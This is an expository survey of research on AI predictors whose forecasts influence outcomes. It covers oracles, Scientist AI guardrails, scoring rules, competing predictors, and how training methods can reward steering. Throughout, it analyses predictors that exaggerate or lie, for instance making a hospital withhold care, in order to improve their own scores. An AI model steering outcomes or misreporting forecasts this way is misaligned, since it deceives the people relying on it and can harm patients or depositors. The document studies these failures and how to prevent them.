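Myopia also matters for oracles that can give only short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a list of answers that people believe to be harmless. If the oracle cares about rewards over many questions, it may give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same can happen if the operators split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that supply five bits each, and can't check either half until they have both.

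But myopia alone doesn't prevent steering. A myopic predictor in the public case still announces 100%, because the run it causes improves the score of that same prediction. Lonely CDT also rules out less than the title of Shimi and Hubinger's paper suggests. They point out that a lonely reasoner can still pursue a long-term plan if no agent's decision lies between its act and the result. It might start building a paperclip factory if it expects, based on its prior, to carry on with the work later. A fully consequence-blind predictor would automatically be myopic, since it ignores all effects of its answers, including those on later questions.

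### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI. Their first account of how it should handle its own influence, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), resembles the counterfactual oracle. People would ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. Bengio and colleagues warn that if this assumption contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could count as valid. Actually hiding some answers at random avoids this problem, because the assumption is then sometimes true. They instead add a check, in which a second instance of the system estimates what will happen if people see the first one's answer. The first answer stays the same. For the bank, the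 first instance would estimate a 30% chance of a run, and the second would estimate that printing 30% leads to a 24.6% chance.

The 2026 version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divides the work between two components and no longer relies on the system to ignore its influence. The Predictor estimates probabilities, including the probability of a run for any number the newspaper might print, which in effect supplies f. The Scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect, determines what to release. If several forecasts would come true once released, the Scaffold selects one by written, audited criteria, such as a preference for less harm.

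*AI Safety* (2026) requires the Predictor to be consequence-invariant, which is a condition on its training. Training uses a fixed set of data, and no step may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its released answers. The Predictor can still forecast those effects in detail, so it isn't consequence-blind, but its developers intend it not to favor any answer because of them. The paper presents this as one part of a larger system of safeguards, in which the Predictor would, for instance, estimate the consequences of installing a software patch before another AI system was allowed to install it.

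A guardrail compares releasing an answer with staying silent. It takes the log-odds of harm, log(q/(1 − q)), under each option, and blocks the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. Counting a run as the harm, and with a 30% chance of one if the newspaper prints nothing, the calculation for the bank's three fixed points is:

| Forecast released | Change in log-odds of a run, compared with silence |
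|---|---|
| 10% | −1.35 |
| 60% | +1.25 |
| 90% | +3.04 |

With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would let the Scaffold print only one forecast, 10%. That forecast would be true, and the bank would probably survive. But choosing the forecast for its effect would clearly be steering. The design moves this choice from a trained network to rules that people wrote and can read, but someone must still decide which outcomes count as harm.

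The criteria can also conflict. If no forecast would come true, the paper allows the Scaffold to choose one that comes close to minimising the gap between the forecast and its result. In the example of the government guarantee, if forecasts are limited to whole percentages, that forecast is 49%. It leaves a 70% chance of a run, so it misses by 21 percentage points. A forecast of 50% misses by 45 points, but it triggers the guarantee and cuts the chance to 5%. The Scaffold's rules would have to specify how much accuracy to give up to reduce the chance of a run.

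The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might happen to produce a harmful Predictor. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. One is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some over others. The other is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If the fraction were one in a million and training multiplied it by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured either. Their argument assumes that the harm requires many coordinated errors or a few very large ones. An honest forecast of 90% contains no error, so the theorem doesn't protect the bank from it. The bank depends instead on the guardrail and the rule for choosing among fixed points. The paper leaves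 open whether its guarantees hold when several Predictors interact.

### Announcing a range

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since that is why they consult it, and tries instead to remove the oracle's choice of answer. His oracle announces a set of probabilities for an event. A reader may act on any part of the set, so the event's resulting probability must lie in the set whichever part she adopts. Every probability in the set must also result from some part she could adopt. If several sets meet these requirements, the oracle must announce the smallest.

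For the bank, the calculation starts from silence, which leads to a 30% chance of a run. The set contains that number, the 24.6% chance that results from announcing it, the 19.5% chance that results from announcing 24.6%, and so on down to 10%. If the answer has to be an interval, and announcing a range never produces a reaction outside those that the single numbers in it would produce, the oracle announces "10% to 30%". Heitzig proves more generally that, for rising, continuous response functions, the interval runs from the chance under silence to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach from there.

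The oracle has no discretion, and it doesn't need to prefer any outcome. Depositors also learn less, because they aren't told where in the range the chance lies, or that 60% and 90% would have been self-fulfilling too. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but for this bank the answer must then stretch at least from 10% to 90%, which is hardly useful. He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision, and designers would have to make it before the oracle answered anything. Under the first rule, the answer depends heavily on how depositors respond to silence. If silence led to a 65% chance of a run instead of 30%, the oracle would announce "65% to 90%", and depositors who read that might well start a run.

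## Can a different scoring method remove the incentive to steer?

Making a predictor ignore its influence requires control over how it reasons. Finding a scoring method that makes honesty the best choice under any decision theory would be simpler. Under the usual scoring rules, a small exaggeration lowers the forecaster's score by less than the more predictable outcome raises it. A designer can change the relative sizes of these two effects.

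For yes-or-no forecasts, a different scoring method can remove the incentive to steer, within limits. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Chan's 2022 paper *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* studied particular forms of response function. Theorem 5 in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper covers every response function whose slope has a known bound.

The best report overstates the truth by f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p), where g is the slope of the curve G that defines the rule. Depositors determine f′, but the designer chooses G. Suppose she takes

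G(p) = e^(Kp)/K,

which has slope g(p) = e^(Kp). Then g(p)/g′(p) equals 1/K everywhere. If the slope of f stays between −L and L, the forecast misses the truth by at most L/K, and a large enough K makes this as small as she likes.

The table applies the rule to the bank. The last column gives the forecaster's penalty for a small overstatement when the true chance is two thirds, divided by the penalty for the same overstatement when the true chance is one half.

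| K | Announced chance of a run | True chance | Relative cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.5% | 93.8% | 5 |
| 30 | 93.9% | 92.3% | 148 |
| 100 | 91.5% | 90.9% | 17 million |

At K = 100 the forecast is off by only 0.6 percentage points, but the penalty for an error depends heavily on the probability being forecast. If overstating a 50% chance by one point costs the forecaster a cent, the same mistake about a two-thirds chance costs about $173,000. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a system trained this way might predict much worse near 50% than near two thirds.

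Their Theorem 6 shows that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect. If a rule keeps the error below half a percentage point whenever the slope of f is at most 1, it must penalize a one-point exaggeration over a thousand times more heavily at some chances between 25% and 75% than at others. The minimum ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The bank also still fails, because this G rises with p and the system therefore prefers the highest fixed point. Under the mirror-image rule, with G(p) = e^(K(1−p))/K, it announces 9.4% when the true chance is 9.8%, so the designer's choice of rule still decides what happens to the bank. An evidential predictor in the twin case would seal the same numbers.

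### Why a third outcome makes it harder

With three outcomes, Theorem 7 rules out even this. For any limit on the forecast's influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule is guaranteed to prevent.

The reason lies in the shape of G, which is like a bowl above the triangle of possible forecasts. Contour lines on the bowl join forecasts that would get equal scores if they were true. If the forecaster moves her report a short way along a contour, the penalty depends on how sharply the contour bends. A contour that surrounds a circle in the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere, so part of it must be fairly straight. The proof constructs a response function that moves the true probabilities uphill, across the contours, as the report moves along this straight part. Exaggerating along the contour lowers her score slightly, but the uphill movement raises it by more. A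 yes-or-no forecast has no contour to move along, which is why the exponential rule can work there.

Splitting a three-way question into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help if the three forecasts must add up to 100%. The sum of the three scores is then itself a proper scoring rule for the original question, and the theorem covers all such rules.

But the unavoidable error may be small. When the influence L is weak, the proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 × L, measured as straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The quadratic rule guarantees an error of at most 0.82 × L. The theorem does not establish how much a practical rule could improve on the quadratic one.

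### Asking what would happen if

The newspaper could also ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each way people might respond. No single probability of a run was correct in the example of the government guarantee, but "5% if the government guarantees deposits, 70% if it doesn't" is correct whatever the government does after reading it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also makes conditional forecasts, giving a range of temperatures for each scenario of future emissions.

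Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if the forecast makes no further difference to it once we know which condition holds. They prove in Theorem 1 that, when a forecaster knows only the diagram of causes and effects, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the condition blocks every connection in the diagram between the forecast and the outcome.

This requirement is hard to meet for a bank run. If depositors read the newspaper themselves, a forecast conditional on the guarantee leaves out their direct reaction to it. The newspaper would have to condition on how many of them withdraw their money, which is almost the same as conditioning on the run. Conditional forecasts work better for a reader choosing from a list of options.

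A forecaster can steer such a reader by lying about the option she then rejects, as the expert in Othman and Sandholm's example did. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The hospital asks the predictor for both numbers and gives extra care if the predicted risk is lower with it. An honest predictor would get an expected quadratic score of 0.68, because the hospital would give the care and the predictor would be scored on its 20% forecast. A predictor that reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it gets an expected score of 0.82, because the hospital withholds the care and the predictor is scored on its accurate 90% forecast.

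In that example, the forecast for the chosen option is true. Boeken and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a scoring rule can also reward a false forecast for the chosen option. They assume that the outcome is forecast-invariant, so a correct forecast exists. The rule still fails if a false forecast of something easy to predict can score higher than a true forecast of something hard to predict. Under the quadratic rule, forecasting 12% for an event with a 10% chance scores 0.819 on average, while a true forecast of 50% scores 0.5. In the proof, the reader takes the hard-to-predict option after any accurate forecast and the easy one after that particular false forecast. The forecaster therefore scores higher by lying about the option the reader takes.

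Few readers behave this perversely. The theorem shows only that no ordinary scoring rule works for every reader, so a method might still work if it assumes a sensible reader or measures more than one outcome.

### Paying for good outcomes

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that ordinary scoring is not enough, even when the decision maker uses forecasts sensibly. If she always takes the option with the most attractive forecast from a single expert, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that she takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it.

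In a 2020 paper on decision scoring rules, Oesterheld and Conitzer dropped the equal treatment of outcomes and had the decision maker pay the expert in proportion to how good the outcome is. If the hospital pays 1 when the patient survives and 0 otherwise, the expert expects 0.8 with extra care and 0.1 without it, so it wants the hospital to give extra care. But the expert would expect the same 0.8 if it claimed that the risk with care is 5% instead of 20%, because the hospital would make the same choice.

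Boeken and colleagues add a second payment to remove this freedom. Suppose the hospital knows that the two options differ in expected survival by more than 0.5. It can then add a payment for accuracy, equal to 0.5 times a strictly proper score that lies between 0 and 1. An honest expert expects 0.8 for survival plus 0.42 for accuracy, or 1.22 in total. An expert that misleads the hospital into withholding care expects at most 0.1 plus 0.5, or 0.6. The expert therefore recommends the right option and reports that option's risk honestly, though it still has no reason to be honest about the other option.

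Under this method, the predictor still has an incentive to steer, but toward outcomes the decision maker wants, so somebody must be able to say how good each outcome is.

### Paying only for the mismatch

Boeken and colleagues' other remedy comes closer to making the predictor's decision theory irrelevant. They propose using repeated outcomes to estimate the mismatch between forecast and truth, then basing the score on that mismatch alone, so that a more predictable outcome doesn't raise the score.

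The estimate is simplest with two outcomes. Suppose the newspaper announces one probability p for two similar banks, and each independently has the same chance q of a run. Count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and write y₁ and y₂ for what happens. Boeken and colleagues' formula then reduces to the product of the two errors, so the forecaster pays a penalty of

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Because the two outcomes are independent, the average penalty is (q − p)², the squared mismatch. If both banks respond to forecasts as the one in the example does, the average penalty is 0.003 for announcing 100% and zero for announcing 10%, 60% or 90%. A single squared error can't isolate the mismatch, because you can't tell from one outcome whether the forecaster was wrong or just unlucky.

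Under this payment, all three decision theories lead to a fixed point in the public case. They also do in the twin case, because an evidential reasoner no longer gains from its twin's effect on predictability. The method works even if the outcome isn't forecast-invariant, as long as a correct forecast exists.

This method doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster announces, since 10% and 90% both carry no penalty. It also needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't be used for one-off events. Bank runs fit this requirement poorly because a run on one bank can frighten another's depositors. If no forecast would come true, as in the guarantee example, the forecaster picks the one with the smallest mismatch, regardless of the effect on the bank.

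In 2011, Chen and colleagues proposed another method. The decision maker picks options partly at random and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option she took. If the hospital withheld care from 1% of patients, it would multiply the scores in those cases by 100. The forecaster then can't gain by making an option less likely, because the larger score makes up for the smaller chance of receiving it. But the hospital would have to withhold useful care at random. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad options, and may not know the exact probability of choosing each option.

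### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors answer the same conditional questions. With two, each earns its own score minus the other's, so their payments always add up to zero. Both scores refer to the same event, and the part that measures predictability cancels. Under the quadratic rule, a predictor that says p while its rival says r earns an expected

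2(r − q)² − 2(p − q)².

When two predictors are scored against each other, making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival.

To combine the answers, the hospital uses the more attractive of the two forecasts for each option, then takes the option that looks best. Hudson assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Theorem 2 then shows that in every equilibrium (where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own answers), the hospital takes the best option and both predictors forecast its outcome honestly.

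The proof starts from the fact that each predictor expects a score of zero in equilibrium. With two predictors, this is because either could copy the other and get zero, and they can't both get more. Suppose both say "90% without extra care, 95% with it". One could change its second answer to the true 20%. The hospital would act on that more attractive forecast and give the care, and the honest predictor would score 2 × 0.75², or 1.125. Since that is more than zero, the original answers were not an equilibrium.

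Making a bad option look better than it is fails too. If both predictors claim that the risk without care is only 10%, the hospital withholds care. One predictor could switch to the true 90% without changing the decision, because the hospital would still use the other's lower figure. The predictor that switched would score 1.28. So whenever both predictors tell the same lie and it misleads the hospital, one of them can score higher by reporting the truth.

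Hudson's Theorem 5 shows that a scoring rule must be zero-sum in this way if it treats all outcomes alike and some decision rule makes it work for every consistent ranking of outcomes. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers have to build them in.

The result is weaker for options that the hospital doesn't take. A predictor has no reason to lie about them, but it also has little reason to be accurate, beyond avoiding an error so large that its rival could profit by getting that option chosen. If the hospital always took an option on which the predictors disagreed, honesty would be strictly best for every option. But if the answers contained slight random errors, the hospital would be choosing almost at random. Hudson's more practical suggestion is to randomise only among options that the hospital would be willing to take.

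How finely the decision maker describes her options also matters. A diner who asks only about restaurants leaves the dish open, and a forecast that she won't enjoy her meal may lead her to order something cheap. Predictors can handle a long list of options by comparing one half with the other and repeating this with the better half, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons. With more than two predictors, the decision maker may prefer to average their forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that this also works if groups of predictors can act together, because the others can jointly expose a liar.

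### Testing the competition

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the option with the highest predicted value. Hudson trained predictors with the logarithmic score and deliberately let the training process adjust their forecasts based on how those forecasts affected the decision maker's choice.

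Without competition, predictors learned to steer. They became the most accurate about the option the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. When the forecast for an option was inaccurate, training rewarded predictors for steering her away from that option, which removed the pressure to correct the forecast.

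Two forms of competition prevented this. In one, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical answers. In the other, the experimenter randomly switched off parts of the network, which made it produce two slightly different forecasts. Both improved accuracy across all options, and the decision maker's results kept getting better.

A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson first suggested that this was because training covered a wider range of options, and later that small disagreements gave the predictor with the more accurate forecast an incentive to get its option chosen. The results held under several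 changes to the set-up, including a different scoring rule and a decision maker who averaged the forecasts. But they come from one toy environment, and Hudson calls for tests with real data.

### Does the decision maker have to state her values?

Hudson's main objection to decision scoring rules is that somebody must specify how much each outcome is worth. The rules may also fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or her ability to report them. Caspar Oesterheld argued in an online exchange with Hudson that the decision maker doesn't need a formula for her values, because she can wait to see what happens and then pay what she thinks it was worth.

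Hudson answered that it is safer for a person to choose an option after seeing its predicted consequences than to have the choice made for her according to a stated set of values. Oesterheld replied that she can choose this way under either method. He also noted that competing predictors have to take her values into account too. For example, if she is choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud, neither predictor will put much work into forecasting how she would like the mud.

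Oesterheld's deeper worry is that people will judge forecasts less well than they would judge a single actual outcome. A list of probabilities for every possible future is enormous, and people make systematic mistakes about risk, so predictors may search for options whose forecasts merely look good. This is a real weakness of Hudson's method, because the theorem guarantees the option that the decision maker prefers after seeing honest forecasts, whether or not she understands them. Oesterheld grants that competition can handle some preferences over risk for which no decision scoring rule exists, but he considers this advantage unimportant.

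Competition also resembles a market in which traders bet on what each option would lead to. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post on the same method, Hudson says that pairing off the traders would make such a market efficient, but doubts that anyone who could ask the experts directly would need one.

### What if the competitors are identical?

Hudson's proof holds the rival's forecasts constant while a predictor considers its own. A causal reasoner does the same even when the rival is identical to it. An evidential reasoner that is sure its twin will give the same answer expects a net score of zero whatever it says, because its twin's identical score is subtracted from its own. It therefore gains nothing by steering the hospital or by being honest. An updateless reasoner that chooses one policy for both copies is equally indifferent.

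This is an argument from the definitions, and Hudson's paper doesn't address it. If it is right, competition makes steering pointless for evidential twins without giving them any reason to tell the truth. Their answers would then depend on something outside the score, such as a slight preference for shorter answers or for getting easier questions later.

One possible reply is that real copies are never perfectly correlated. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% chance to its rival answering "90% without extra care, 95% with it" regardless of the predictor's own answer. An honest answer has an expected score of 0.011, while giving the same false answer scores 0. A small amount of independence therefore restores the incentive to be honest, but at 1% of its normal strength, so a fairly weak competing motive could outweigh it.

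The hospital could strengthen the incentive by using predictors with different designs and data, but they would then have different information, and Hudson's theorem assumes they have the same information. Suppose two drugs carry risks of death of 20% and 30%. Both predictors estimate the first risk correctly, but one honestly reports a mistaken estimate of 60% for the second. The better-informed predictor can report 19% for the second drug. The hospital then chooses that drug, and this forecast is off by 11 points while the rival's is off by 30. The dishonest predictor scores 0.156, whereas an honest report would have led the hospital to the better drug and scored zero. Hudson acknowledges the assumption of shared information and reports that slight differences between forecasts in the experiments didn't lead to dishonesty, though those forecasts came from a single network.

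The experiments also show a practical way to avoid the problem of identical twins. The predictor that competed against an exact copy of itself still learned to be accurate, because training held the copy's answers fixed while adjusting the predictor's own. If training had adjusted both together, the difference between their scores would always have been zero, and the predictor would have learned nothing.

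## Which way of reasoning would training produce?

Developers choose a neural network's training data, the score and the procedure that adjusts the network, but they don't directly choose its decision theory. The resulting forecasts may fit causal reasoning, evidential reasoning or neither. A post on an AI safety forum argued that accuracy alone would determine which kind of reasoning a predictor uses, because any capable predictor would learn to pick the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score. Its author later withdrew the argument.

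### A retracted argument

The argument was about a hypothetical system that watches an AI laboratory through a camera and predicts what the camera will record next. Researchers consult it before hiring someone or choosing a project, so its predictions affect what the camera records. A powerful enough system would learn this, and its only accurate predictions would be fixed points. Some fixed points would score better than others, and the system would supposedly output the best one.

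In the post's example, two coworkers, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting, and Bob asks the system what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. The system would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

A commenter answered with an algorithm that doesn't behave this way. It starts with some forecast, simulates the world a million times given that forecast, moves the forecast 1% of the way towards the answer that the results support, and repeats this about 10,000 times. In the commenter's example, the forecast went from 0.5 to 0.505 and eventually almost to 1, although another stable answer had a better expected score. This happened because the algorithm never compares the stable answers, like the causal reasoner that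 drifted down to 30% in the altered bank example.

The author replied that training acts on the whole network, so it would favour any internal method of finding fixed points that happened to find high-scoring ones. The author gave up this claim too in the retraction. Suppose a predictor gives future A a probability of 70% and future B a probability of 30%, and people act out whichever future it prints. The data will then contain A 70% of the time, so the predictor's probabilities are already right. Training will improve its description of A, but won't shift any probability to B, even if B is much easier to describe.

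To illustrate how much score this gives up, suppose that describing the details earns an average logarithmic score of −1 in future A and −0.2 in future B. Including the score for predicting which future occurs, the 70/30 predictor would average about −1.37, while one that always printed B would average −0.2. Training by small corrections still stays at 70/30. The author concluded that the weights would instead reflect what is simple for the network to learn, which might still produce odd predictions.

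Abram Demski's 2019 parable of the Predict-O-Matic, about a company that builds a general prediction machine, suggests that parts of the machine might search for self-fulfilling predictions even if training doesn't. The story compares these parts to traders in a prediction market, where anyone who can bring an event about can profit by betting on it first. In the extreme case, an "assassination market", a trader could bet on someone's death and then kill them. A part of the network that learned to make its own predictions come true might gain influence in a similar way.

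Commenters doubted that such a part would survive ordinary training, since effort spent on anything but the current prediction reduces accuracy. One suggested choosing at random among the strategies with the best 5% of track records. A strategy that relied on a surprising prophecy would then do worse, because the prophecy might not be announced. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to this debate, argues that a predictor could make self-fulfilling forecasts without modeling itself in detail, merely by believing that extremely good predictors exist.

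### What a gradient step leaves out

Most neural networks learn by gradient steps, which are small adjustments in the direction that would have improved the score. Treutlein and Hudson explain in a forum post why these steps can lead to honest forecasts even when the forecasts affect the outcome.

Suppose the newspaper's network announces a 90% chance of a run, then adjusts its forecast after seeing the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a run pushes the forecast up with a strength of 0.4, and no run pushes it down with a strength of 3.6. When the forecast is 90%, runs happen nine times out of ten, so the average upward push is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the average downward push is 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36. The pushes cancel, so the forecast stays at 90%. The calculation takes each outcome as given, so it leaves out the fact that a higher forecast would have made a run more likely.

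In general, the average push is

g′(p)(f(p) − p).

A forecaster that counted its influence would add a second term, g(p)f′(p), from the earlier derivation of the best report. At 91%, the first term is about −0.015, which pushes the forecast back towards 90%. Adding the second term brings the total to about +0.98, which pushes the forecast up towards 100%. Programmers can remove the second term with a stop-gradient, which makes the software use the value of f(p) but treat it as a constant when working out which way to move the forecast.

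The first term is zero at every fixed point and, for the usual rules, nowhere else. It doesn't depend on how predictable the outcome is at each fixed point, so the training can't rank them.

Developers can also retrain the network completely in each round. They publish forecasts, collect the outcomes, find the forecast that best fits those outcomes and publish it. This is called repeated risk minimisation, and it replaces p with f(p) each time, like the newspaper that corrects yesterday's number. It converges from any starting point under Banach's slope condition, and from nearby starting points if the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove that for small gradient steps to converge from nearby, the slope at the fixed point only has to be below 1, as long as f and the scoring rule are smooth there and g′ is positive.

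| Slope of f at the fixed point | Complete retraining | Small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Moves away | Converge |
| 0.4 (bank at 10%) | Converges | Converge |
| 1.225 (bank at 60%) | Moves away | Move away |
| 0.64 (bank at 90%) | Converges | Converge |

The slope of −2 describes readers who overreact by doing the opposite of what they read. If the fixed point is 50%, complete retraining moves a forecast from 49% to 52%, then to 46%, then to 58%. Steps a quarter as large move it from 49% to 49.75%, then to 49.94%.

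For the bank, both methods end at 10% or 90%, depending on which side of 60% the network starts on. A causal reasoner would make these forecasts in the twin case, but the network makes them in the public case, where a causal reasoner would announce 100%. So instead of CDT, this kind of training produces forecasts that don't account for their own influence at each step and then adapt to its results.

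The theorem assumes that the training procedure has access to f(p). In practice it uses only single outcomes, but these have the same effect on average, and other researchers have proved a similar convergence result for that case.

More often, developers train a predictor on historical data, which its forecasts can't affect. Treutlein and Hudson think such a network may learn an accurate model of the world and learn to report what the model implies, without learning to influence outcomes, because training never rewarded that. Once depositors read its forecasts, what the model implies changes with the report, and the network has to make the two match. The only stable solutions are fixed points, but whether the network reaches one depends on what it has learned to do internally. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a network trained with the right incentives may still pursue some other objective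 on new questions.

The result extends to any method that keeps "regret" low, meaning the gap between the forecaster's score and that of an expert who knew the true chance each day. The forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when its average prediction error does. This equivalence depends on judging the expert by the outcomes that the forecaster's announcements produced. A newspaper that announces 90% every day has no regret by this standard. If the expert is instead judged by the outcomes that would have followed from publishing the expert's own forecasts, the newspaper's regret is 0.072 points a day, because announcing 100% would have scored that much better.

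Markets can also produce honest forecasts if no trader is too large. In the earlier example, a single trader with 196 shares had enough at stake to push the price to a dollar. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the market settles close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight.

### Rewarding whatever scored well

The protection disappears when a training method compares the scores that different forecasts earned. Suppose developers run one program that announces 90% and another that announces 100%, each for many banks like the one in the example, and keep the program with the higher average quadratic score. The first averages 0.820 and the second 0.892. Individual scores vary a lot, so the developers would need more than 300 forecasts from each program for the difference to exceed twice its standard error. With enough data, though, they would keep the program that exaggerates, even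 if they didn't know why it had scored well.

According to Treutlein and Hudson, common forms of reinforcement learning have the same effect. A policy-gradient method tries varied forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Another method learns a value for each forecast and picks the one with the highest value. In the public case, both methods use S(p, f(p)) as the reward for a forecast p, so the reward includes the forecast's effect on depositors.

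This is a practical concern for language models that write out their forecasts in words. A developer can't take a gradient through the choice of a word as they can through a number, so reinforcement learning is a natural way to train on the score. It can reward steering if the model's forecasts are published and then scored on what follows, but not if every question was resolved before training began, because the forecasts can't change those outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson mention a possible safeguard, which is to separate the output that affects the world from the one that developers evaluate. The newspaper would print one randomly drawn forecast and score another, drawn independently.

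### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how easily developers could bring back an incentive that gradient training had hidden. The paper describes small tests in which a learner could score well either by predicting better or by changing the data.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best honest prediction for each is zero. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next step and can be predicted perfectly. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss on the second number, but it lowers the total loss over time if the first number usually varies enough.

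In the second test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| | Defected last time | Cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next move. The researchers trained the program on its current reward alone, so it should have defected.

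Ordinary gradient training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance to make later rounds easier. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both made this more common, though the way learners were scored hadn't changed.

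Looking further ahead explains only part of this effect, because the effect appeared even when replacement followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acted on a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on its last move too, so it tends to have a higher reward and to survive selection. This resembles evidential reasoning, although no part of the system reasons about evidence.

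To separate the two explanations, they tested a different outer training method, which produced cooperation only when it added up rewards over more than one step. They also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Even with no outer selection and no weight on future rewards, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation with defecting after defection. The rewards in those two cases are 0 and −0.5, which hid the advantage of defecting.

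As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, the next learner in that copy benefited. This reduced cooperation to close to the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in places with ten learners and replacement after every step.

The rotation failed in the researchers' most realistic test, a simulated news recommender. The program predicted which articles users would click, and its choices changed what users liked and who kept using the service. In 20 paired trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users' interests faster and further. Only stronger predictors showed this extra shift, and below 60% accuracy population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Because the researchers built the feedback into the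 simulation, the test shows that a training method can amplify such an effect but doesn't measure how large the effect is on real platforms.

Rotation wouldn't solve the newspaper's problem in the public case either, because an exaggerated forecast raises its own score rather than a later forecast's. If a newspaper trained twenty networks with a stop-gradient, published forecasts from all of them for a year, and kept the one with the best record, this selection would directly reward steering even though the training hadn't. Hudson's later experiments also deliberately produced steering by letting training adjust forecasts for their effect on a decision maker.

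### Reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like problems

In the twin case, the outcome depends on how the program generally behaves, and the particular forecast being scored has no effect on it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies reinforcement learning in environments of this kind. One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers couldn't tell which it had chosen, and careful days would look better. But if the car were known to always drive carefully, other drivers would cut in front of it, and careful driving would be slower and less safe than the random trial suggested.

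Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the best one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always pays 5 more than taking one, but the chance of finding 10 in the opaque box equals the learner's probability of taking one box. A learner that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5. They prove that the learner's eventual behaviour must be ratifiable if its behaviour converges, its estimates become accurate, and it ends up choosing the actions it values most. In this problem, that means taking both boxes and earning 5.

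A learner that stops exploring too early could settle on taking one box because it would never find out that the other action yields more. More exploration would correct this.

The learner may also never settle on a policy. In one problem, Death has predicted which of two cities you will go to and waits for you there. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time, but a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't do this. In a variant, the ratifiable policy is to choose one of the cities, Aleppo, two thirds of the time. A learner that shifts its choices gradually was run at least 20,000 times at each setting, and it converged reliably on this mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

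Gradual learning doesn't always settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and proved that gradual learners never settle in it, because near the only ratifiable policy their adjustments push them away from it. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. They had no proof, but in five runs a simpler learner's choices kept cycling, with each cycle longer than the last.

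The behavior that looks like a failure in Newcomb's problem would be desirable in the sealed forecast. If the program can report only 90% or 100%, learning a value for each report leads it to 90%, because that report scores higher whatever the twin announced. Bell and colleagues contrast their learners with methods that assign values to whole policies, which earlier work had shown to reach the best policy by evidential standards. Such a method would choose 100%, because that policy scores 0.892 and the 90% policy scores 0.820.

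| Training method | Public case | Twin case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with outcomes held fixed | Fixed point | Fixed point |
| Learning a value for each forecast | Steers | Fixed point, if it settles |
| Comparing whole predictors by score | Steers | Steers |

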